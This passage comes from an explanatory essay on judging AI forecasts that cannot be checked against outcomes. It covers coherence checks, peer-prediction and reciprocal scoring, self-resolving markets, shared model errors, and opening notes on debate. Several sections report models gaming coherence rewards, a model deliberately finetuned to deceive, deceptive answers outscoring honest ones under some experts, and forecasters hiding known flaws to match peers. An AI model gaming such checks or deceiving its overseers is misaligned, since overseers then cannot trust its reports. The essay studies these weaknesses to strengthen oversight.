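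Developers could avoid most of this problem by training a model only on text from before a chosen date, which would also let them test it over much longer periods. A model that had read nothing written after 1988 could answer the nuclear-weapons questions from that year, and developers could score its 25-year forecasts immediately. They could also use those scores as a reward, so that the reward for forecasts over decades would be based on known outcomes.

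The training texts would have to be dated correctly, because one modern introduction to an old book could reveal what happened later. There is also less old text to learn from, so a poor result might only show that the model was weak. People who know how history turned out would be choosing the questions, which could bias the selection. Using questions written at the time, as Tetlock did, avoids that bias.

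A lack of independent evidence is harder to fix. Developers could write thousands of questions about the 25 years after 1988, but the collapse of the Soviet Union would affect many of the answers. The years from 1900 to 2025 contain only five separate 25-year periods, so a model could learn lessons from the twentieth century that don't hold in the twenty-first.

For human extinction, more history would not help at all, because humanity survived every period that developers could use.

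## Checking whether a set of forecasts is coherent

Suppose a model puts the chance of human extinction at 8% by 2050 and 6% by 2100. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because extinction by 2050 would also be extinction by 2100. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, and an overseer can test this as soon as the model answers.

### A bet that can't lose

Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its negation. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A bettor sells both tickets at the model's prices and collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor owes $1 whatever happens and keeps 10 cents. If the two probabilities added up to 90%, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

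Philosophers call such a guaranteed win a Dutch book. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can make one against a set of probabilities exactly when the set is incoherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to test and train language models, since it requires no outcomes. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the total stake is at most one ticket:

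guaranteed profit = max over stakes b of [min over possible outcomes of Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for statement i, xᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, and a negative stake means selling. In the example, selling half a ticket of each type guarantees 5 cents.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this profit also measures how far the forecasts are from the nearest coherent set. The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one of the model's two forecasts must be wrong by at least 5 percentage points. The bet doesn't show which one, and the real error may be much larger.

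Checking many forecasts together can reveal inconsistencies that checking them in pairs would miss. If a model gives each of three rival candidates a 40% chance of winning, any two of these forecasts are compatible, but the three together add up to 120%.

### Generating linked questions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this kind of test for models whose answers people can't verify. They found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, sometimes gave very different evaluations to a position and its mirror image. They also asked GPT-4 for forecasts and found strong violations in 11% of negation pairs and 59% of tests of Bayes' rule. These two figures aren't comparable because a negation pair had to be off by more than 20 points to count, while the measure for Bayes' rule used a square root, so a gap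 of just over 4 points was enough.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put all the checks on a common scale. They started with 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote negations, paraphrases and combinations of these questions, and a further check rejected sets that didn't have the intended logical relation. Each forecaster answered every question separately. Five of the ten checks were:

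| Check | Rule | Forecasts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% and 50% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | A 8%, B 6% |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | A 70%, B 80%, both 40% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | A 50%, B given A 40%, both 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | B 50%, A given B 40%, A given not B 20%, A 35% |

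The others covered paraphrases, "or" questions and longer combinations.

Incoherence is easier to detect when related questions are asked in separate sessions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for 14 related forecasts about a stock in a single prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, presumably because the model could make its answers consistent with each other. In separate sessions, even an irrelevant remark could make the incoherence about ten times worse. One of the most harmful remarks was a note that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%.

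### The arbitrage and frequentist measures

For the arbitrage measure, Paleka and colleagues imagine a market that changes its price as people trade. A bettor who moves a statement's probability from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) dollars if it turns out true and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it turns out false. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For a probability p of an event and q of its negation, it is

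−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

If the forecasts are 60% and 50%, the bettor moves them to about 55% and 45% and makes about 1 cent either way. Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of 1 cent or more as a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points in total, but they allow a profit of nearly 6 cents, because the same gap is a larger relative error when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

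The frequentist measure allows for noise. Even a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world would give slightly inconsistent answers if it ran the simulator 400 times for each question and reported how often the event happened. For negation, the measure is approximately

|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))

This is 0.14 for 60% and 50%. The threshold is 0.129, which the simulator would exceed only about 1% of the time.

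### Do coherent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues compared violations with Brier scores on questions that had resolved. These are the correlations across forecasters for the frequentist measure, where a positive number means that forecasters with more violations were less accurate:

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.87 | 0.69 |
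| Negation | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Or | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Errors on a general knowledge test correlated less strongly with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so coherence checks may measure something about forecasting beyond general ability. But the comparison included at most 14 forecasters, many of them the same model with a different prompt. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.66 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. The conditional check's correlation also looks high partly because it was picked from the best of ten checks.

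Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 newer models that forecast stock returns. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91. The training data for some of the models may have included the outcomes, which would make those models look both more accurate and more coherent.

These results come from events that resolved within days or months. To test longer-range forecasts, Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 sets of linked questions that resolve by the end of 2028. The questions in one set are whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy, and whether both will happen. Researchers can already measure coherence violations in forecasts on these questions, but they need the outcomes to learn whether more coherent forecasts are also more accurate over several years.

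### Adjusting forecasts to make them coherent

If we change forecasts of 60% that an event will happen and 50% that it won't to 55% and 45%, the sum of the two Brier penalties falls by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves in general that moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent one lowers the total penalty in every possible outcome.

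Adjusting forecasts to make them coherent improves their total accuracy only slightly, and can make individual forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this adjustment improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was right.

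Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers in a similar way. It generated linked questions, found the coherent probabilities that the bettor would move to, and reported the one for the original question. The adjustment reduced violations of the check it used, especially for negation, but did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues had earlier prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, strong negation violations fell from 11% to 3%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17%.

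Yuan and colleagues got better results by training a second model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. The second model received the forecasts and reasoning for a group of linked questions, and its training penalised inaccuracy on resolved questions, incoherence, and large departures from the original forecasts. Its revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced coherence violations by 82% to 90%.

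Coherence doesn't seem to have caused the gain in accuracy. The Brier score improved by 9.7% without the penalty for incoherence, and by 8.9% when the model read ten separate forecasts of the same question instead of linked questions. Neither result differs significantly from the original 9.3% gain. But without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts coherent, it did so perfectly, but its Brier score got 4% worse.

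Training for accuracy can improve coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a small model on about 52,000 news questions with known answers. Its forecasts for events up to 2028 became 44% more coherent on an arbitrage measure and 19% more coherent on a frequentist one, even though the training did not reward coherence.

### Coherent forecasts can be badly wrong

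Forecasts of 99% for an event and 1% for its negation pass the negation check, as do forecasts of 60% and 40%, because both pairs sum to 100%. If the event's true probability is 30%, the first pair is off by 69 points and the second by 30, but no bettor can guarantee a profit against either. A reward for coherence therefore doesn't depend on how close the forecasts are to the true probability. A model that believes 60% receives the same reward for reporting 99% and 1% as for reporting 60% and 40%.

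Adding more checks rules out some easy ways to pass. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails when a question has three mutually exclusive answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model search for checks that the first is likely to fail. But a model can pass every check by assuming one detailed future and giving 100% to whatever happens in it and 0% to everything else. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

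Coherence can still go with accuracy among models that nobody has trained on the check. Suppose an event's true probability is t, and a model's two answers are

event: t + b + e₁

negation: 1 − t − b + e₂

Here b is an error that affects both answers, such as overestimating how fast technology advances, and e₁ and e₂ are independent random errors with variance s². The two answers add up to 1 + e₁ + e₂ because b cancels, so the check detects only the random errors. The first answer's expected Brier penalty exceeds the minimum by b² + s². If models differ mainly in how noisy they are, the ones with fewer violations will be more accurate.

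A model trained to pass the check could learn to calculate the second answer by subtracting the first from 100%. The violations would disappear, but the first answer would be exactly as inaccurate as before. If b is 20 points and s is 10 points, the extra penalty is 0.05 both before and after training. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own repeated answers, or using coherence to label statements as true, has the same problem.

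Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B directly on the betting penalty, while also rewarding correct answers to factual questions. Negation violations almost disappeared, but in two of the four training runs, the model's accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of failure, one in which every probability was 50% and another in which the answers were extreme and agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

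Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on the statements used for the bets, wherever the true answer was known. With this addition and a weaker betting penalty, eight of ten runs met the standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. Four more runs with the original betting penalty also stayed accurate on average. Developers have no true answers to use this way for forecasts that nobody can check.

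### Applying coherence to causal claims

An overseer can also use coherence to check claims about treatment effects. In a trial, the effects in separate subgroups must average to the overall effect:

Σ (share of patients in group g) × (effect in group g) = overall effect

Suppose a trial shows that a drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points overall, and half the patients carry a genetic marker. If a model predicts that the drug raises recovery by 30 points among carriers and 20 among the rest, its predictions average 25 points, so at least one is wrong. This check can catch more errors than the negation check because the overall effect comes from real data. But any pair of effects that averages 20 points passes, including +20 and +20 or +60 and −20. If a developer penalised the squared gap between the average and the trial's result, the reward would tie the predicted overall effect to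 real data, but not the predicted difference between the groups.

The overseer must allow for chance in the trial's result. With 750 patients split evenly between drug and placebo, and recovery rates of 60% and 40%, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the trial couldn't rule out an average effect of 25 points. With 7,500 patients, the margin would be about 2 points, which is small enough to rule it out. The group shares must also come from the same population as the overall effect.

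The averaging rule works for differences in recovery rates, but not for odds ratios. If half the patients start with a 50% chance of recovery and half with a 5% chance, the drug that triples everyone's odds raises overall recovery from 27.5% to about 44%, which multiplies the overall odds by only 2.1. An overseer who expected the group odds ratios to average to the overall one would reject a correct claim.

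Claims about individual treatment effects (ITEs) must fit the trial too. In the 60/40 trial, the shares of patients helped and harmed must differ by 20 points, so a model's prediction that the drug helps 50% and harms 10% contradicts the result. But populations A and B both fit the overall result, so this check can't distinguish between them.

The overseer has to be careful about what "if" means in forecasts about policies. In the mask example, the honest conditional forecasts were 324,000 deaths if the government adopts a mandate and 240,000 if it doesn't. Since the two decisions are equally likely, a coherent model must forecast 282,000 deaths overall. These three forecasts pass the expected-evidence check, although the first two seem to show that a mandate increases deaths.

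The model predicts 270,000 deaths if every government had to adopt a mandate and 300,000 if none could, and the difference is the mandate's true effect. These two numbers average 285,000, so an overseer who mistook them for conditional forecasts would wrongly call the model incoherent. The overseer should instead check that each number is the average of the model's forecasts for severe and mild pandemics under the same policy.

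## Scoring forecasters against one another

An overseer who can't observe the outcome can still score a forecast by comparing it with other forecasters' answers, which economists call peer prediction. A well-designed version gives each forecaster a reason to report its evidence honestly if the others do too. The method can't reveal a mistake that all the forecasters make.

### Paying for agreement

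The simplest way to score forecasters against one another is to reward them when their answers match. If each forecaster expects the others to work out the right answer, each does best by working it out too.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another can match without careful analysis. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and all three win a prize if their answers match. If all three answer zero, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, so this is an equilibrium, and it takes the least work. The other two answers are equilibria for the same reason. 500 million is the only equilibrium if the forecasters know that one of them always does the full analysis, and expect anyone who does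 it to get the same result.

Rewarding agreement also discourages forecasters from reporting unusual evidence. Suppose many AI models judge whether a rejected health law would have raised mortality. Each starts with an estimate of 10%, then reads different evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. A model whose evidence points to "yes" should raise its estimate to 31%, which implies that, on average, only 38% of the other models found evidence like its own. If the developer rewards agreement, every model therefore does better by answering "no", whatever its evidence.

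### Rewarding evidence instead of agreement

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a remedy in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The overseer uses one forecaster's answer to predict another's, then scores the first forecaster by applying a proper scoring rule to that prediction. In the example, the overseer turns a "yes" into a 38% forecast that a second model will also answer "yes", and a "no" into a 22% forecast. If the first model has "yes" evidence, the actual chance that the second answers "yes" is 38%. The first model's expected Brier penalty is then 0.237 if it answers "yes" and 0.265 if it answers "no". It does best by answering honestly, even though it expects most other models to answer "no".

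The overseer has to know the starting probability and how reliable the evidence is, and both are hard to know for a question nobody can check. It also remains an equilibrium for all the models to give the same answer. If every other model always answers "no", a model receives a penalty of 0.047 for answering "no" and 0.148 for answering "yes". When all the models are honest, their average penalty is 0.187, so they would all do better by ignoring the evidence and always answering "no".

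Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) doesn't require the overseer to know these numbers. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The answer then earns

log(share who gave this answer / average share that people predicted for it)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. An answer therefore earns more when it is more common than people expected. With many models, the scores in the example would be:

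| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The law would have raised mortality | +0.85 | −1.17 |
| It would not have | −0.19 | +0.07 |

In the first row, 80% of the models answer "yes", although their average prediction was about 34%. A model with "yes" evidence gives this case a 31% chance, so its expected score is 0.13 for answering "yes" and -0.31 for answering "no". If all the models give the same answer and predict that all of them will, the ratio is 1 and their answers score 0.

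Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and update them rationally. The example assumes that its models meet these conditions.

### Predicting a panel of superforecasters

Reciprocal Scoring, the method Karger and colleagues proposed, divides forecasters with strong records into independent groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. Their theory gives each forecaster a total cost of

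a × (forecast − truth)² + p × (forecast − others' average)² + cost of effort

where a measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth and p is the size of the prize. If everyone's research produces an independent, unbiased estimate, each person does best by reporting their own estimate. A bigger prize then encourages more careful research.

This result is unique only if *a* is above zero. If nobody cared about the truth, a group in which everyone added 50,000 deaths to their estimate would also be in equilibrium, because anyone who stopped would move away from the average. The same would be true of a language model trained only on the matching prize.

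In their first study, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for prizes for accuracy, to compete for prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, or to enter a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. For each quantity, participants gave a central estimate and four other points on their probability distribution.

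| Group | Median error, central estimate | Median error, all five points |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal Scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery (control) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Zero is the lottery group's average error, and lower is better. The lottery group's median is below zero because a minority of very bad forecasts raises its average. People who tried to match the panel were as accurate on central estimates as those who tried to match reality. On the full distribution, they were slightly less accurate (p = 0.03), but still clearly more accurate than the lottery group.

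The researchers told participants that the superforecasters would be scored on how closely they matched other superforecasters. In fact, the superforecasters competed for prizes based on outcomes. The study shows how people behave when they believe that nobody in the system is scored against outcomes, but it can't show how well the panel would have forecast if that had been true. This limits what the study can show about policy counterfactuals, because a panel forecasting them can't be scored against outcomes.

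Participants may also have paid little attention to the panel and made their own best guess, whichever way they were rewarded. When asked how many earthquakes there would be on one day, the superforecasters gave a median forecast of 180. The median was 133 among people rewarded for matching the superforecasters and 130 among those rewarded for accuracy.

### Thirteen pandemic policies

The second study used Reciprocal Scoring on questions without answers. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then predicted how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies. Asking about immediate adoption avoids the problem that made mask mandates appear to increase deaths. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median.

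The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They predicted that the top-ranked policy, a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, would prevent more than 40,000 deaths. They ranked a $20 billion vaccine prize last because they expected it to have almost no effect on deaths that year.

This correlation shows that a second team of similar people would probably produce a similar ranking. The ranking could still be wrong, because both teams might read the same epidemiological models and news stories and make the same mistakes.

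Only the forecast without a new policy could be compared with what happened, and it was much too low. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths, while the United States reported about 379,000. By the forecasters' median estimates, there was only a 25% chance of more than 333,000 deaths.

The ranking could still be right. If a mask mandate prevents 10% of deaths, it saves 28,000 lives on the forecasters' baseline and 37,900 on the real one, and the other policies' effects might grow in the same proportion. Later research also found that limits on large gatherings do relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their study was considerably stricter than many of the orders and recommendations American governments issued.

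In a survey after the tournament, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. The score rewards predicting the other team's median, and all seven gave the reason that their own team's median was a good guide to it, even if inaccurate.

A forecaster may also leave out information she doesn't expect the other team to have. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team is unlikely to miss it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person's discovery won't move the team's median much unless that person convinces the others. The calculation also doesn't hold for 50 copies of one language model, because the others will probably miss an article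 that one copy misses.

### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the last report is r, a forecaster who moved the market from q₀ to q earns

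r × log(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

A forecaster's score is how much her report improves on the previous one in cross-entropy, a measure of how well one probability forecast predicts another, here the market's last report. If she moves the market from 50% to 60%, she earns 0.06 if the last report is 70% and loses 0.06 if it is 40%. Her expected score is highest when she reports the value she expects, on average, for the last report.

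However, she may be able to influence that report. Suppose the market is at 50%, and everyone knows that her evidence will move her to either 49% or 99%. It moves her to 49%. The next forecaster has hardly any evidence of his own and will believe whatever she reports. If he is the last forecaster, she earns almost nothing by reporting 49%, but about 0.64 by claiming 99%.

Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay a flat fee to the last k forecasters and score only the earlier ones. After each scored forecaster reports, at least k others add independent evidence before the market closes, which outweighs a false report. The number required depends on how good that evidence is. If everyone's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that 21 later reports bring a scored forecaster's expectation of the last report to within one percentage point of her true belief,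 whatever she reports. If it points the right way only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149 later reports.

Honest reporting is then an equilibrium under five assumptions:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Everyone is rational and cares only about expected payment, and all of them know this | A participant wants to influence the published forecast |
| Everyone starts from the same beliefs, including about what each piece of evidence would mean | Two groups draw opposite conclusions from the same facts |
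| Different evidence always leads to different forecasts | Others can't infer a participant's evidence from her number |
| Given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's | Several participants rely on the same flawed study |
| Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is close to conclusive | No available evidence bears on the question |

The last assumption rules out some of the questions an overseer might most want such a market to answer. For example, the 60/40 trial can't show whether the drug harms nobody or 40% of patients. If participants have only its data, later forecasters will know no more than earlier ones, and the last report will match the belief everyone started with.

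Identical reports remain an equilibrium, but an unattractive one, because the formula scores improvement over the previous forecast and anyone who repeats that forecast scores zero. Participants could also all swap "yes" and "no", reporting 30% when they mean 70%, though it is hard to see how they would coordinate. Srinivasan and colleagues have only theoretical results for the market and call for experiments.

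A manipulator who wants the market to show a high number may not care about losing money. In an ordinary prediction market, other traders can profit by correcting the price, because the market eventually pays out based on what happened. Here they profit only if the last forecaster agrees with them.

Random closing gives some protection against manipulators. If 50 forecasters arrive in random order and 5 are manipulators, there is a 10% chance that a manipulator makes the last report. The organiser can reduce the damage further by averaging several late reports. But manipulators who arrive earlier can still mislead honest forecasters who take their reports at face value.

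Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest putting trusted forecasters last, which gives everyone before them a reason to be honest. This seems the best answer when an organiser has such people, but it relies on their judgment. It also helps little when a developer fills a market with copies of one model, since a flaw in that model would affect every report.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. Two models, a source and a target, answer the same question. A third model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how likely the target was to write its answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is

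log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t)

where A_s is the source's answer and A_t is the target's. If reading the source raises the probability of the target's answer from 10% to 40%, the source earns log 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the source loses 0.69. The models that answer the question take turns as source and target, while the expert stays separate, and Qiu and colleagues average the scores that each model earns as a source.

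The score doesn't require the two answers to match. A correct solution to a hard problem can often help the expert guess where a weaker model will go wrong, but a wrong answer is less useful for guessing how a stronger model will solve the problem.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium if all the models, including the expert, start from the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The expected score measures how much information one answer contains about another. Distorting an answer can't add information, but it doesn't always remove any. If a model always swapped "yes" and "no", its answers would be just as informative to an expert that accounted for the swap.

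They also used the score for training. They first finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To restore its accuracy, they collected answers to 37,079 questions from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of the size, served as the expert. They then trained the less accurate model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. It regained most of the lost accuracy. It regained less when a model judge chose the better answers, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

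None of this training used the correct answers, but three of the four copies were honest, and Llama had known many of the answers before the researchers taught it to deceive. The training restored knowledge that a model already had, and didn't teach it anything that all the copies had got wrong.

Qiu and colleagues had model judges grade honest and deceptive answers from 1 to 10. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a tiny expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on the source, and a misleading source hurts its predictions more.

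They also measured how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct:

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no quantity such as correctness tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, so a developer who chose a stronger expert to be safe would have trained the model toward wrong answers.

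Results also depended on the subject. Across topics within mathematics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. An overseer of policy counterfactuals has no such set and would have to assume that an expert chosen on other subjects also works on this one, which is risky given how much results vary between subjects.

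Deceptive models can also outnumber honest ones. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

The assumption of shared beliefs is unrealistic, and Qiu and colleagues prove a second result without it. If the models' beliefs differ but all come from the same population of beliefs, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, and each of the theorem's two limits on the models' beliefs allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 2.7. The formula then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% confidence that no model can gain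 more than 0.1 by being dishonest. The experiments suggest that smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### When all the models make the same mistake

All these methods encourage models to report what their evidence suggests, but the same evidence may mislead every model. An error that all the forecasts share doesn't change the distance between them, so comparing them doesn't reveal it, just as a coherence check doesn't reveal a model's systematic error.

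Suppose all the models in the truth-serum example have read the same flawed study, so 80% of them answer "yes" although the law would not have raised mortality. If none of them knows about the flaw, their predictions of one another's answers stay the same. "Yes" is again more common than they predicted, and scores 0.85.

The score for language models can penalize the only model that is right. Suppose an expert assigns a 90% probability to the target giving a popular wrong answer. If a source gives the same answer, the expert's probability rises to 95% and the source scores 0.05. If the source gives the correct answer instead, the probability falls to 70% and the source scores −0.25.

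A model that finds the flaw may therefore score best by hiding it. Suppose a self-resolving market stands at 70%, and a model discovers that the true probability is 30% but expects later forecasters to stay at 70%. It would lose 0.34 by reporting its honest best estimate of 30% and nothing by repeating 70%, which it knows to be wrong, so the reward is no longer anchored. Letting forecasters publish their reasons would help, since a good explanation of the flaw might change the last report.

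How often this happens depends on how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since two models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

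Agreement can be even higher in specialised subjects. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

The evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act almost as a single forecaster. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors can be strongly correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question, plus or minus independent random amounts of about 15 points, would have errors with a correlation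 of about 0.92.

Spiro's bias figures are more informative. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A forecaster rewarded for matching such models would learn to overestimate it too.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than an overseer might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

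p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this only to 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models when they used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using more accurate models would have reduced shared errors more reliably than pairing models from different families.

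They also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the answers. The overseer asks both models about two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test finds those 6 but misses the other 4, in which at least one model rejects the true claim. If both models reject the true claim, they agree on a coherent but wrong answer.

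Gorbett and colleagues report that, in the worst case for the models' written answers, 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. An overseer could apply the same test to a policy counterfactual by asking separately whether a law would have raised mortality and whether it would not have. Models trained to be coherent would pass the test even if they shared a false belief.

A better safeguard is to give the reference forecaster evidence that the scored model lacks. A developer could have a model predict a drug's average effect from the plan for a trial, then score it against a second model that is given the results. The second model's errors would then depend less on what the two models learned in training. This works only where such evidence exists. For one patient's treatment effect, or the effect of a law that no comparable place has passed, the second model would have little more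 evidence than the first.

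## Using AI assistance and easier questions to judge hard claims

When no other evidence can replace the outcome, someone has to judge the claim itself. Researchers in scalable oversight have tried two ways to make that judgment more reliable. One is to have other AI systems help the judge by looking for errors, splitting the question into parts or arguing opposite sides. The other is to make a model truthful on questions with known answers and hope it stays truthful on the rest, or to look for signs of truth inside the model without using any answers.

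### Critics and subquestions

The simplest form of AI assistance is a critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's answer. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, described a related project at Google DeepMind, where an AI system with a search tool wrote fact-checking reports for human raters. One danger was that the raters would trust it too much. Suppose raters working alone are right 60% of the time on every kind of question, and the assistant is right 80% of the time. Raters who always copy the assistant improve to 80% overall, but their accuracy on the questions it gets wrong falls from 60% to zero. An overseer can detect that drop only by separating the questions the assistant got right from those it got wrong, which requires knowing the correct answers.

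Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version called iterated amplification, which combines the answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard one. If the hard question is how many deaths a health-insurance law would have prevented had legislators not rejected it, the subquestions might be how much similar laws reduced deaths elsewhere, how many people this law would have covered, and whether it would have worked as well as those laws did. Records can help answer the first two. The third is still a policy counterfactual, and splitting it further only produces smaller counterfactuals.

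### A debate about a rejected law

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent.

In a hypothetical state that rejected Medicaid expansion, 20,000 adults like those Meyer and Wyse studied die each year. Two models debate whether expansion would have prevented at least 300 of those deaths.

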